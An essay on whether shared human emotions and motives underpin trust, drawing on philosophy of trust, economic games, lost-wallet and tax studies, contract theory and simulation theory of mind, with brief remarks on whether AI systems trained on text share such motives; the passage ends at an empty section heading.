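# Shared human nature as a hidden foundation of trust between people

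## What trust is, and what shared human nature is supposed to add

Trust is a willingness to be vulnerable to another agent because one expects good will, or at least good conduct, from it. One of many explanations for that expectation starts from what people have in common. Nearly everyone can feel guilt, gratitude and anger, wants company and a good reputation, and reasons in ways that other people can follow. "Shared human nature" refers to these common emotions, motives and ways of thinking, whether evolution produced them or each society develops them anew in its children. If this explanation is right, promises and loans depend partly on a psychology that both parties already have and that contracts, courts and audits don't supply. The idea also comes up in arguments about AI systems, which learn from human writing but have not had a human body or childhood.

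In *Is Trust Obsolete?*, the media scholar Judith Donath (2021) describes how parents commonly come to trust a new babysitter. The sitter first watches the child while the parents are at home but busy, then alone for an hour, then for longer stretches, until the parents go away for a weekend. By then they are confident for several reasons. A locked desk keeps her out of the family's papers. She wants the work, and neighbours would hear about a complaint. The parents have also come to think that she is fond of the child. But they have never seen how she copes when the child wakes at three in the morning with a fever. They leave anyway, presumably because they assume that the same things would frighten her and that she would respond roughly as they would.

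### Constraints, sanctions, trust and reliance

Donath gives the example of an owner who wants to be confident that nobody will break into an empty house. The owner can fit deadbolts and window gates, which are constraints because they make burglary impossible. An alarm wired to the police station is a sanction. It leaves burglary possible but makes it unprofitable, provided the burglar knows about the alarm and expects it to lead to an arrest. Alternatively, the owner may trust the neighbours, either because they are not the sort of people who burgle houses or because they value their relationship with the owner too much to risk it. Formal mechanisms such as locks, alarms, contracts, audits and penalties can replace trust to a surprising degree. As a teenager, Donath hitchhiked, never alone, and sized up each driver in a few seconds. Now she gets into strangers' cars alone at night without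 a thought, because a ride-hailing company knows who both people are and where the car is.

Reliance is a weaker notion than trust. To rely on something is to count on it to behave a certain way without assuming anything about its motives, as people rely on alarm clocks. The philosopher Annette Baier, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* discusses at length, distinguished the two by what follows a failure. A clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner, whereas a person who breaks a trust betrays someone, "or at least" lets them down. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that most later writers kept only betrayal and dropped the idea of letting someone down. That idea is worth keeping because it covers minor failures, such as a sitter forgetting bath time, that it would be absurd to call betrayal.

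Baier explained the difference between trust and mere reliance by good will. The parents count on the sitter to look after the child because she cares about the child or about them, not out of fear or habit. Critics reply that people often trust strangers without supposing that the strangers care about them, which is why the definition above also allows for good conduct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, past some threshold, the more a person watches and constrains another, the less they trust them. Parents who follow the whole evening on a hidden camera are relying on the sitter rather than trusting her.

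The political scientist Russell Hardin thought that most trust requires no good will. By his definition in *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), one person trusts another because the other values continuing their relationship and so has a selfish reason to take the first person's interests into account. Hardin called this encapsulated interest. For example, a babysitter who wants to be asked back makes the parents' interests partly her own. In *Internet Capital* (2004), Hardin accepted that people sometimes trust for other reasons, such as a belief in someone's moral commitments or character, but thought those cases were much rarer.

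Donath objects that Hardin leaves out emotion. On her account, trust is a positive feeling about another person, based on the belief that their intentions are good, and it shows in how it feels to trust, to be trusted and to be cheated. She discusses a story from Dostoyevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* that Hardin often used. A lieutenant colonel regularly lends money in secret to a merchant, who repays it each time and adds a present. When the officer learns of his transfer and asks for the last loan back, the merchant claims to know nothing about it. For Donath this was never trust in the full sense, because the merchant had none of the feelings that go with it. Hardin's theory explains the ending rather well, because the merchant no longer had a reason to be honest once the relationship was about to end. But it has trouble explaining why so many people in the merchant's position would have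 paid.

### Two games

Economists study the same problem with games in which the incentives are explicit. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect without consulting each other. Suppose each gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets $5 and leaves the cooperator with nothing. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does ($5 instead of $3 if the other cooperates, $1 instead of nothing if the other defects). So two self-interested players both defect and get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each.

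Repeating the game gives Hardin's idea a precise form. A player who defects on a cooperator gains $2 now, but loses $2 in every later round if the other player then refuses ever to cooperate again. Defecting is therefore no longer profitable once the players expect more than one further round on average. In the last round, the full temptation to defect returns.

*Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe, 1995) describes a trust game played only once. Two anonymous players each received $10. The first could send any part of it to the second, the experimenters tripled that amount, and the second chose how much to return. If the first player sends all $10, the second has $40, and both come out ahead if the second returns more than $10 but less than $30. A purely selfish second player returns nothing, so a first player who expects selfishness sends nothing. The design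 excluded reputation, contracts and punishment, and even the experimenters could not tell who had done what.

According to the summary in EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, 30 of 32 first players sent money, $5.16 on average. Of the 28 partners who were sent more than a dollar, 12 gave back a dollar or nothing, and another 12 gave back more than they had been sent. Senders lost about 50 cents on average. When Berg and colleagues ran the game again with new players who had read a report of these results, senders gained about $1.10 on average.

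This is hard to explain if encapsulated interest accounts for nearly all cooperation, since the players had no relationship to continue. It is also weak evidence for a common human nature, because the players in the original game were all undergraduates at one American university, and more than two fifths of the partners who could have reciprocated did not. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants and found that people sent less in Africa than in North America, and that the amount sent depended on whether the partner was real or simulated. Sending money also does not measure trust alone, because a first player may simply enjoy gambling. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, included risk tolerance among the motives they examined in 7,236 people from six rich countries.

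### The thesis as three claims

"People trust each other because they share a nature" is too vague to test. It contains at least three claims:

1. **Prediction.** People can anticipate one another because they think alike.
2. **Motive.** People have motives that make promises hold when nobody is checking. Guilt, for example, may work as a commitment device, something that makes a promise believable by changing what its maker will later want or be able to do.
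3. **Signals.** People give off signs of those motives, in their faces, voices and behaviour, that others can read.

Accurate prediction, readable signs and decent motives do not always occur together. A good confidence trickster predicts the victim accurately and shows all the right signs, but lacks decent motives. A traveller from far away may have ordinary decent motives but a manner that the locals cannot read. The players in the trust game never met, so they had no signals to go on, yet most of them sent money.

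*Homo cooperans* (2026), a study led by the economist Armin Falk, reports an experiment that indirectly tests the prediction claim. It involved 101,123 people in 125 countries, each paired with an anonymous person from the same country. According to The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026), a participant could take $100 or $70, and if both partners took $70, the researchers would donate $400 to climate action. The choice resembles a prisoner's dilemma, except that the gain from cooperating goes to a cause instead of the players. Worldwide, 69 percent cooperated, but participants guessed on average that only 47 percent of their compatriots would. People guessed too low in 124 of the 125 countries.

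So people are poor at predicting how strangers behave in the aggregate, and they err towards suspicion. If everyone had assumed that others would choose as they did themselves, the average guess would have been 69 percent. Many participants evidently thought they were more cooperative than their neighbours, so they were not fully using whatever they knew about others from their own case. As for motives, a majority willing to give up $30 is some evidence of a common disposition, but national rates ranged from 28 to 92 percent. With that much local variation, people cannot judge how far to trust a particular stranger from the common disposition alone.

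### Is it similarity that does the work?

Mark Bailey made a short version of this argument in a September 2023 essay for The Conversation, which Scientific American also ran as *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works*. Bailey argues that trust requires both predictability and the expectation that others will act as they should. People can meet both conditions for each other because they "share the same human experience", but AI systems cannot because they are alien. Bailey gives the example of a child running in front of a self-driving car. A human driver would instinctively avoid the child and could explain the decision afterwards, but the car might calculate that hitting the child was best, and nobody could find the reason among its trillions of parameters.

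Part of this has dated, because AI systems now explain their choices fluently when asked, and the dispute has moved to whether the explanations are accurate. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes had already raised that doubt about people. His reply, *Why humans can't trust humans*, is Bailey's essay almost line for line with "human" in place of "AI". He argues that nobody can inspect the trillions of connections in a driver's brain either, and that the driver's explanation is a rationalisation that gives trust false support. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2021) had made a similar point without the parody in *two minute statement on just ai*. She argued that AI need be no more opaque than a human brain or a large government, and that engineers can design a digital system to record every step of its development and use.

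Downes is right about opacity, and an argument for trusting people that depended on seeing inside them would fail. Bailey's better point survives because it doesn't depend on that. If two people's minds work alike, each can consult their own mind to understand the other. The parents can guess how a feverish child will affect the sitter without scanning her brain. The parody does show that the likeness needs evidence. As Downes puts it, some humans are predictable to other humans through shared experience, "but this doesn't extend to other humans".

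A more radical reply locates trust in groups rather than in individual natures. *Why AI cannot yet be trusted*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents this as a hypothesis. It argues that groups notice deviation and push back against it, mostly without anyone deciding that they should. The essay cites experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which people spent their own money to punish free riders. Cooperation held while they could do this and collapsed when they could not. It also cites research on reputation, in which one betrayal outweighs a long record of honesty, although a single failure does little harm to a reputation for ability. On this view, the sitter's private feelings matter less than how many people would hear about it if she behaved badly.

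That is a real correction, because it means a group can function with some members who lack the usual feelings. In Donath's terms, though, it is largely a theory of sanctions, which here depend on anger, unease and gossip rather than courts or contracts. Even by the essay's account, individuals have to feel these emotions. Shared emotions are therefore still needed, but in the neighbours as well as, or instead of, the sitter. The theory is also weakest where trust matters most. A baby cannot report what happened over the weekend. In the trust game, nearly half of the second players returned more than their partner had sent, even though they knew that nobody could trace their choices.

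### Evolved or learned

People might be alike because they inherited the same dispositions, or because every society teaches much the same lessons. Distress at another person's pain is plausibly inherited, while promise-keeping may be learned. In Hardin's reading of David Hume, no society can last unless possession is stable, property is transferred by consent and people keep their promises. Hume called these laws of nature, but Hardin takes them to be sociological principles that people adopt because they are so useful. A practice could therefore be universal without being inborn.

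Researchers have not settled how much of people's handling of norms is inherited and how much is learned. *Why AI cannot yet be trusted* mentions the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, who argues that cultural evolution explains this behavior better than an inherited mental module does. It also mentions Gillian Hadfield and colleagues, who consider it an open question whether the urge to punish is innate or develops from seeing others enforce rules.

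Whether the motives behind trust are learned or depend on inherited emotions may make little difference between two people, since the sitter has her conscience either way. It could matter a great deal for a system that learns from text. Developers first train a language model to predict very large amounts of mostly human writing, a stage called pretraining. If people acquire these motives largely through stories, arguments, scolding and praise, then much of what they learn from is in the text, and a model might acquire something like the motives along with the words. If the motives depend on inherited emotions, the text contains only descriptions of guilt by people who already feel it. A model could learn from these descriptions exactly when a person would feel guilty, and so predict people well, without having anything in it that made cheating unattractive.

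Text may not convey even what people learn, because children learn norms partly by suffering the consequences of breaking them. *Why AI cannot yet be trusted* goes further and concludes that training cannot instil the mechanism. It calls training data a mere projection of the mechanism, most of which nobody writes down. Its premises don't support so firm a conclusion, because how much of the mechanism can be taught depends partly on whether people inherit it or learn it, and the essay itself says this is unresolved.

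## Estimating how much an institution relies on ordinary human motives

Whether people inherit their scruples or learn them, it is possible to estimate how much a particular institution depends on them. The method is to work out what people would do if they had no scruples and compare that with what they really do. It has four steps:

1. Name the conduct that the institution needs, such as declaring income, handing in lost property or collecting a child on time.
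2. Work out what a purely self-interested person would do, given the penalties and the chance of getting caught. This has to include informal costs such as losing customers, because a selfish person would mind those too.
3. Compare the result with what people do.
4. Test other explanations of the gap between the two. People may overestimate the risk of punishment, for instance, or somebody may be checking on them in a way that the second step overlooked.

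Whatever remains after the fourth step is a rough measure of how much the institution relies on guilt, sympathy, pride and other motives it doesn't supply itself.

### Why people pay tax

Suppose a tax office audits 1 percent of returns at random and makes anyone it catches pay the missing tax plus a penalty of 75 percent of it. Someone who evades 100 in tax has a 99 percent chance of keeping the 100 and a 1 percent chance of having to pay it plus another 75, so the expected gain is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 75 = 98.25. Evasion would stay profitable on average until the audit rate passed 57 percent. Ordinary caution doesn't explain much of why people pay either, since few people would refuse a bet with these odds and stakes. A selfish taxpayer would therefore declare nothing, yet in rich countries most people pay most of what they owe, so by this arithmetic nearly all the revenue depends on conscience.

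A large field experiment in Denmark undermines that conclusion. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them. The audits uncovered almost no evasion on income that a third party, such as an employer or a bank, had already reported. Evasion was substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported, but third parties reported most income, so the overall rate was modest. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (2010), the economists concluded that advanced economies owe their low evasion more to this reporting than to any moral reluctance to cheat.

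The first calculation was wrong to put the chance of detection at 1 percent. A tax office can compare an employee's return with the employer's report without auditing anyone, so it will notice a missing wage almost every time. If the chance of detection is 95 percent, evading 100 brings an expected loss of 66.25, so a selfish person pays and the gap almost disappears for wages. Danish employees may be scrupulous, but we can't tell from their tax returns, because they had so little opportunity to cheat.

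Some of the gap remains for self-reported income, where evasion was substantial but not total. Fear could explain part of it, if taxpayers believe that audits are much more common than they are. The letters are some evidence against this. They led people to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by third parties. People who already thought detection was nearly certain would have had no reason to respond, so at least some recipients had been underreporting because they expected to get away with it. The letters can't show how many of the others were honest and how many were afraid of being caught, because both groups file the same returns.

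The employer's honesty also needs explaining, since an employer and a worker could agree to understate the wage and share the tax they saved. In a large firm, many people would have to keep the secret and any one of them might report it, so self-interest is probably enough to keep the employer honest. It may not be enough when a householder pays a builder in cash. Conscience therefore matters to the tax system mainly for income that nobody else has a reason to report.

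### Lost wallets

A better test is a setting where cheating is easy and nobody is likely to check. In *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues used 17,303 "lost" wallets in 355 cities across 40 countries. Each was a transparent card case containing a key, a grocery list in the local language and three business cards with a man's name and email address. Some also held the local equivalent of $13.45. A research assistant walked into a bank, museum, post office, hotel, police station or similar place and handed the wallet to an employee. The assistant claimed to have found it in the street and to be in a hurry, asked the employee to take care of it, and left without giving a name. The researchers counted how many employees emailed the owner within 100 days.

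Of the employees who received a wallet without money, 40 percent wrote to the owner, compared with 51 percent of those who received one with money. Purely selfish employees would have written in neither case, because they would keep any money and an email takes effort. Adding money raised the rate in 38 of the 40 countries and did not significantly lower it in any. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tested wallets containing $94.15. The rate across those countries rose even as the temptation grew, from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with the smaller sum and 72 percent with the larger one.

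Cohn and colleagues tested several selfish explanations for this increase. Security cameras, other people in the room, and differences between American states' lost-property laws did not account for it. More than 98 percent of the money was still in the wallets that the researchers collected, so employees were not emailing the owner and pocketing the cash. People in a separate survey did not expect a larger reward for returning a fuller wallet.

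Two motives fit the results better: concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief. Employees were 9.2 percentage points more likely to report a wallet if it contained a key, which is valuable only to its owner. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key made no reliable difference. The evidence for the second motive is weaker because it comes from people's answers about imaginary wallets.

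When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 people to predict the American figures, the average guesses fell from 73 percent for an empty wallet to 55 percent for the one with $94.15. A group of 279 leading academic economists guessed 69 percent and 66 percent. Both groups, on average, wrongly expected money to lower the rate. The participants in *Homo cooperans* had underestimated their compatriots across the board, but these forecasters were, if anything, too optimistic about empty wallets.

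There are reasons to be careful with the return rates. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the employees may have followed the example of the assistant, who had apparently just chosen not to keep the wallet. The assistant handed in every wallet, but handing in $94 sets a more impressive example than handing in a grocery list, so the example could have grown stronger along with the temptation and contributed to the effect of money. The news site Silicon Canals points out that the main outcome was whether employees emailed the owner, not whether they returned the wallet. An employee who put the wallet in a drawer and waited for the owner to come back would count as dishonest, which could distort comparisons between countries where people use email to different degrees. The employees were also at work, and looking after lost property may have been part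 of their job. The tests for cameras and witnesses concern the extra honesty that money produced, so they don't rule out that some of the original 40 percent were following their employer's rules.

Even so, it is hard to see how selfishness alone could produce half of these emails. The wallets are much better evidence of informal motives than tax returns are.

### What fills the gaps in contracts

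No contract covers everything, so parties who write down what each owes and can enforce it in court may still rely partly on conscience. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Although the agreement looks complete, neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

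People leave such gaps partly because they can't foresee every event, and partly because agreeing on terms for the ones they can foresee takes time and money. Some conduct, such as how much care a worker took, is impossible to prove in court. The parties may also prefer to renegotiate later, when they know more, or to let a judge decide. And one of them may keep quiet about a problem because mentioning it would reveal something valuable.

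In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example, a worker earns a fixed sum for each box carried across a room. The agreement doesn't mention vases, but one day a vase is in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over, whereas the worker walks round it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this by implied terms, which law and custom add to the written agreement. The worker knows that breaking the vase could mean paying for it, losing the job, getting a bad reputation or hearing complaints, as well as feeling guilty, ashamed or incompetent. A selfish worker would still care about the bill and the job, but guilt matters most when the owner is out and could never prove who broke the vase.

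The worker also has to know what the implied terms are. If the boxes contain medical equipment for badly hurt people, nobody may care about a broken vase, but those people may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. No written rule such as "avoid damage" gives the right answer in both cases. Incomplete contracts therefore depend on the worker being able to predict what the people around would object to and having a reason to mind their objections.

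Courts can settle what an agreement implied, partly by judging which witnesses seem honest, but businesses use them much less than one might expect. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, nearly all of them in Wisconsin. Buyers and sellers commonly exchanged printed forms whose small print conflicted, and filed them unread. When one large packaging manufacturer checked its orders on sample days in four years, between 59.5 and 75 percent had no agreed terms or no binding contract. This was a real risk because the firm could not resell packaging with a customer's design on it. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancelling orders expected to be able to cancel freely if they covered the seller's major expenses, although the law also entitled the seller to the lost profit. Of the 12 agents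 he asked about disputes, only five had ever been in one where both sides had lawyers.

Most of what Macaulay found in place of legal enforcement would work on selfish people, even though the gap between this and what the law alone would enforce looks huge. Suppliers wanted repeat orders, buyers gossiped about bad suppliers, and some large customers issued report cards. One purchasing agent explained that people don't read contract clauses at each other if they ever want to do business again, which almost exactly matches Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest. Large industrial buyers have since built similar arrangements on purpose. Bernstein argues in *Private Ordering, Social Capital, and Network Governance in Procurement Contracts* that their contracts with suppliers work more like private institutions than traditional contracts, and compares them to the institutions that diamond and cotton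 merchants use instead of courts.

Macaulay also found two widely accepted norms, that a firm keeps its commitments and that it stands behind its products. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years, some for 25. His interviews can't show how well these norms and friendships would have worked without the prospect of repeat business. They also come from one industry and one period, and firms with more complicated products may rely more on documents and lawyers. Still, they show why the second step of the procedure has to count informal costs, since an analyst who counted only lawsuits would have mistaken a great deal of ordinary commercial prudence for conscience.

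### When penalties displace good will

Some of the people Macaulay interviewed avoided detailed contracts because they thought such contracts did harm. They said a partner who insists on planning for every contingency shows a lack of trust and then gets only what the agreement requires. If they were right, the effects of penalties and good will cannot simply be added together, because tightening the formal rules could weaken the informal motives that had covered what the rules left out.

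The best-known evidence for this comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind whenever a parent was late. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted late arrivals for four weeks and then had six centres introduce a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four had no fine. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

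Before the fine, the six centres averaged 8 late arrivals a week each, or about one pick-up in twenty. While the fine was in force, they averaged about 16. In the four weeks after it ended, they averaged nearly 19, while the other four centres showed no lasting change. The fine was small compared with a babysitter's wage of 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so it isn't surprising that some parents paid it. It is more surprising that so few parents were late when lateness was free.

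One answer is that parents had felt guilty about taking advantage of a patient teacher, and the fine let them buy extra time with a clear conscience. But Gneezy and Rustichini show that selfish parents could have behaved in the same way. The original contract did not specify what would happen to parents who were often late, so they may have feared something serious, such as the centre expelling their child. They then learned from the fine that the manager would do nothing worse than charge 10 shekels. This also explains why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, since parents did not forget what they had learned. To explain this by guilt, we must also assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. Gneezy and Rustichini could not decide between the two accounts with their data.

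They cite another of their experiments that is harder to explain by fear. Participants who earned a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than those who were offered nothing per answer. Nobody faced a punishment, so the tiny payment seems to have changed how people saw the task.

The day-care result held up when Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their study. *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005) again followed ten centres, this time with records for each family. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. These parents may have had the weakest scruples, or just the most awkward working hours. Survey experiments have given the opposite result. When researchers described a similar day-care centre to people online, respondents said that a fine would make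 them more punctual and that they would return to their old habits when it ended. People may not know how they would react, but no field result from an independent team is available here to compare with the surveys.

A laboratory experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld comes closer to testing good will directly. One player, the agent, received 120 points and chose how many to give up. Each point given up was worth two to the other player, the principal, who could either leave the choice free or first impose a small minimum. A selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum when controlled, so control could only help the principal. In the original 2006 study, agents gave less on average when the principal controlled them. Falk and Kosfeld attributed this to agents feeling distrusted.

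In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the experiment four times with 476 participants, using the low and medium minimums. They largely confirmed that control makes some people less generous, but the loss was usually smaller than what the principal gained by forcing the least generous agents to give something. They then ran a version in which 228 more participants received a flat fee and their choices did not affect anyone's earnings. In this version, the losses from control clearly outweighed the gains. People in these experiments resented control more when their choices were hypothetical than when real money was at stake, whereas the day-care surveys missed an effect that had appeared in practice. Questionnaires can evidently either overstate or understate this effect.

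Control can therefore reduce good will, but the evidence doesn't show that it generally does more harm than good. Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a large enough fine would have made parents punctual. The danger is greatest where an institution relies heavily on voluntary good will and introduces a weak penalty. Because control can change how much good will people show, the gap measures one institution under one set of rules, and an analyst can't assume that the same amount would remain after the rules changed.

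### What deterrence assumes about the person deterred

The purely self-interested person used so far as a baseline has no human sympathies but is still recognisably human. The alarm in Donath's example deters only a burglar who would hate to go to prison, and every penalty similarly depends on what the people facing it want to avoid. A fine does little to deter someone who is already bankrupt. Prison deters people who value their freedom and expect to serve the sentence themselves, and disgrace deters people who care what others think or need their business.

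The person must also understand the threat, believe it, think of it at the right moment and be able to hold back. Someone who is drunk or enraged may fail at the last two. Gneezy and Rustichini note that, in psychological research, punishment works best when it is certain and immediate, and tends to lose its effect as people get used to it. These are facts about how people and other animals learn. An institution with no gap, such as the taxation of wages, still relies on a common nature, but on much less of it than an institution that depends on conscience. Nearly everyone dislikes losing money, including people who feel no guilt about stealing.

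Disgrace lies somewhere between the two. Part of its force is practical, because a person with a bad reputation loses work and customers. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that as people grow up, they also develop the capacity to feel distress, shame and guilt at judgements they only imagine. Adam Smith described this in 1759 as seeing one's own conduct through the eyes of an "impartial spectator". Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite experiments in which very young children spontaneously objected when someone broke the arbitrary rules of a game they had just learned. Someone with this capacity can suffer a social penalty even when nobody is watching, which is when formal penalties are weakest.

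The procedure can't establish that a large gap reveals an inborn moral sense. Even the children in those experiments had spent two or three years with adults who praised and corrected them. Average reporting rates in the wallet study ranged from 14 percent in one country to 76 percent in another, and differences in national wealth did not account for most of that range. Cohn and colleagues found higher rates in countries with more inclusive political institutions, more education and moral norms that extend beyond a person's own group. People everywhere might be born with the same capacity for guilt and learn from those around them whether it applies to a stranger's wallet, or they might learn the guilt as well. The gap would look the same in either case, and also whether a hotel clerk wrote to the owner out of sympathy, because the hotel had trained her to, or because she believed that God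 punishes theft.

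## Predicting another person by imagining oneself in their place

The wallet study shows how many employees write to the owner, but someone about to leave a bag behind a hotel desk wants to know what this particular clerk will do. People seldom have statistics for such questions. They can imagine being the clerk and consider what they would do, and if people think alike, this should help them predict what the clerk will do.

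### Running one's own mind on someone else's problem

Philosophers call this method simulation. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal independently proposed in 1986 that people understand each other largely in this way, and Alvin Goldman developed the idea at length in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997), revised in 2017, sets out their accounts. Parents who wonder how a new babysitter would cope with a fever at three in the morning could proceed as follows:

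1. **Take on her situation in imagination.** They picture the hot, crying child, the dark house and the phone on the table. They also have to set aside what she doesn't know, for instance that the child had a similar fever last month and was fine by breakfast.
2. **Run their own decision-making on it.** They put these imagined beliefs, and an imagined wish to keep the child safe, through whatever process they use for their own decisions. The result is an imagined decision to ring the parents and then a doctor. Simulation theorists describe the process as running "off-line", because nobody actually picks up a phone.
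3. **Ascribe the result to her.** They conclude that she would ring.

Goldman thinks the parents must also look inward and recognise their imagined state as a decision before they can attribute it to anyone. Gordon thinks they need only imagine being the sitter, look at the situation from the sitter's position and ask what needs doing. In both versions, the parents draw their prediction from their own minds.

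The second step matters most for trust, because the parents themselves supplied the wish to keep the child safe. They can use the simulation to predict what a person with that wish would do, but not to find out whether the sitter has it. An honest person who simulates a swindler without adjusting for the difference will predict honest behaviour.

Often a person can predict another without adjusting for differences between them. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* gives the example of two people who have both heard the siren and know that a tornado is approaching. Neither needs to imagine being in the other's place, because their situations are already the same in every way that matters.

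The main rival view, called the theory-theory, holds that people predict one another from general knowledge about minds, most of which they couldn't put into words. One of its principles might be that if someone wants a result and believes an action will bring it about, they will usually decide to take that action. Some supporters think children work out such principles by testing hypotheses, much as scientists do, while others think the core of this knowledge is innate. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared using a theory and simulating to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate the answer from aerodynamics or build a model and watch what happens to it. Someone who simulates another person doesn't have to build a model, because they can use their own mind as one.

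### Evidence for each theory

The two theories are hard to tell apart because they often predict the same thing. Young children, for example, tend to ignore another person's false beliefs. They may not yet be able to set aside their own beliefs during a simulation, or may not yet have learned that people act on what they believe.

Brain damage offers a sharper test of whether people recognise an emotion by reproducing it in themselves. If they do, people who lose the emotion should have trouble recognising it in others, even if they still know all about it. Disgust in Huntington's disease roughly fits this prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that patients who have difficulty feeling disgust also have difficulty seeing it in faces, although their perception and their general knowledge of disgust are intact. But they can still recognise disgust from other visual cues,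 so simulation can't be the only way to recognise it.

Stich and Nichols looked for evidence against the simulation theory in people's wrong predictions. If human decision-making has a quirk that few people know about, someone who simulates should still predict its effects, because their own mind has the same quirk, while someone who relies on a theory that omits the quirk will get it wrong. The forecasters in the wallet study, who wrongly expected money to make employees less honest, may have relied on such a theory about temptation instead of consulting their own reactions. Simulation theorists can reply that the forecasters did simulate but started from poor inputs, since reading about a wallet is different from holding one. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because almost any wrong prediction could come from a badly imagined situation. In *Folk Psychology* (2011),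 a reprint of a 1992 paper, Stich and Nichols call the simulation theory very implausible on the evidence then available. Much of the evidence on self-centred errors, described below, is more recent and favours the theory.

Many philosophers and psychologists now accept a mixture, though they disagree about which part contributes more. In Heal's version, simulation is suitable only for thoughts that follow rationally from other thoughts, as when someone who wants sushi and believes a restaurant delivers it decides to phone the restaurant. Working out what a drug will do to someone's mind takes knowledge about the drug. The parents can therefore imagine what the sitter would decide about a fever, but they need experience or medical knowledge to judge how a sleepless night would affect her attention.

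The two methods can also work together on one prediction. Someone may rely on the rule that Jimmy is happy when he finds a dollar. Imagining Jimmy's day can show when the rule fails, for instance if he finds the dollar on the way home from a funeral.

### What one's own choice says about other people

Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulation is really a form of theorizing. If he imagines being a suspension bridge in a high wind, what he imagines depends on what he knows about physics, and he saw no reason why imagining another person should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that another person, unlike a bridge, is a good deal like the predictor, so the same process run in both heads tends to give the same result. Frank Jackson replied that the predictor must then be assuming the similarity, which is a small piece of theory. Defenders of simulation deny that the predictor has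 to assume it. Salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, whether or not anyone knows what that structure is. In the same way, simulation can work because people are alike, whether or not anyone has thought about it.

A little probability shows how much the similarity is worth. Suppose a student would report a classmate for cheating and wants to guess whether another student at her university would do the same. She has no idea how common this is, so every proportion from 0 to 100 percent seems equally likely to her. If she ignores her own case, her estimate for a random student is 1/2. But her own choice is an observation from the same population. It is nine times as likely at a university where 90 percent would report as at one where 10 percent would, so she should weight each possible proportion *p* by *p* itself. The weighted average is

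∫*p*² d*p* ÷ ∫*p* d*p* = (1/3) ÷ (1/2) = 2/3, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

By the same reasoning, a student who would keep quiet should estimate a 1/3 chance that another student would report. If either student is asking about a population unconnected to their own, their choice is not evidence about it, and the estimate stays at 1/2.

The two students differ by 33 percentage points only because they would act differently, and neither has made a mistake. Yet psychologists call this pattern the false consensus effect, a name that implies a mistake. Lee Ross and colleagues introduced it in 1977. In their first study, as PsyBlog describes it, participants read about a conflict with two possible responses, guessed which one other people would choose and said which they would choose themselves. They tended to think that whichever response they preferred was the more common one. According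 to Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, the effect is reliable across 115 hypothesis tests.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1999) defended the participants. Everyone accepts that the frequency of a behaviour in a population is evidence about what one member will do. Correlation is symmetric, so one member's behaviour is also evidence about the frequency. Dawes complained that some researchers call this inference a fallacy when that member is oneself.

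This defence has limits, because one's own case should count for no more than anyone else's. If the student already knows what 20 others would do, and 10 of them would report, her own choice to report should raise her estimate only from 50 percent to 52. People tend to give their own choice much more weight than this, even when they have accurate information about others. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study by Brian Mullen of game-show contestants who had to estimate how many other people knew the answer to a question. Those who knew it themselves guessed too high, even though better guesses won them more money.

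The calculation may also explain part of the pessimism in *Homo cooperans*. If participants had known nothing except their own choice, the 69 percent who cooperated should have guessed that 67 percent of people would cooperate, and the others should have guessed 33 percent. The average guess would then have been about 56 percent, well below the actual 69 percent. People can therefore be too pessimistic about strangers on average even if those who cooperate expect more cooperation than those who don't.

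A two-thirds chance of being right is low when a child's safety depends on the prediction. One's own reaction is much better evidence when nearly everyone reacts the same way. Suppose the student knows that either 95 percent or 5 percent of people react in a certain way, and thinks the two equally likely. If she reacts that way herself, the chance that another person will too is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or about 90 percent. Simulation should therefore predict alarm at a child's fever much better than it predicts taste in films. A common human nature helps with prediction only where people are nearly uniform.

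### Adjusting too little

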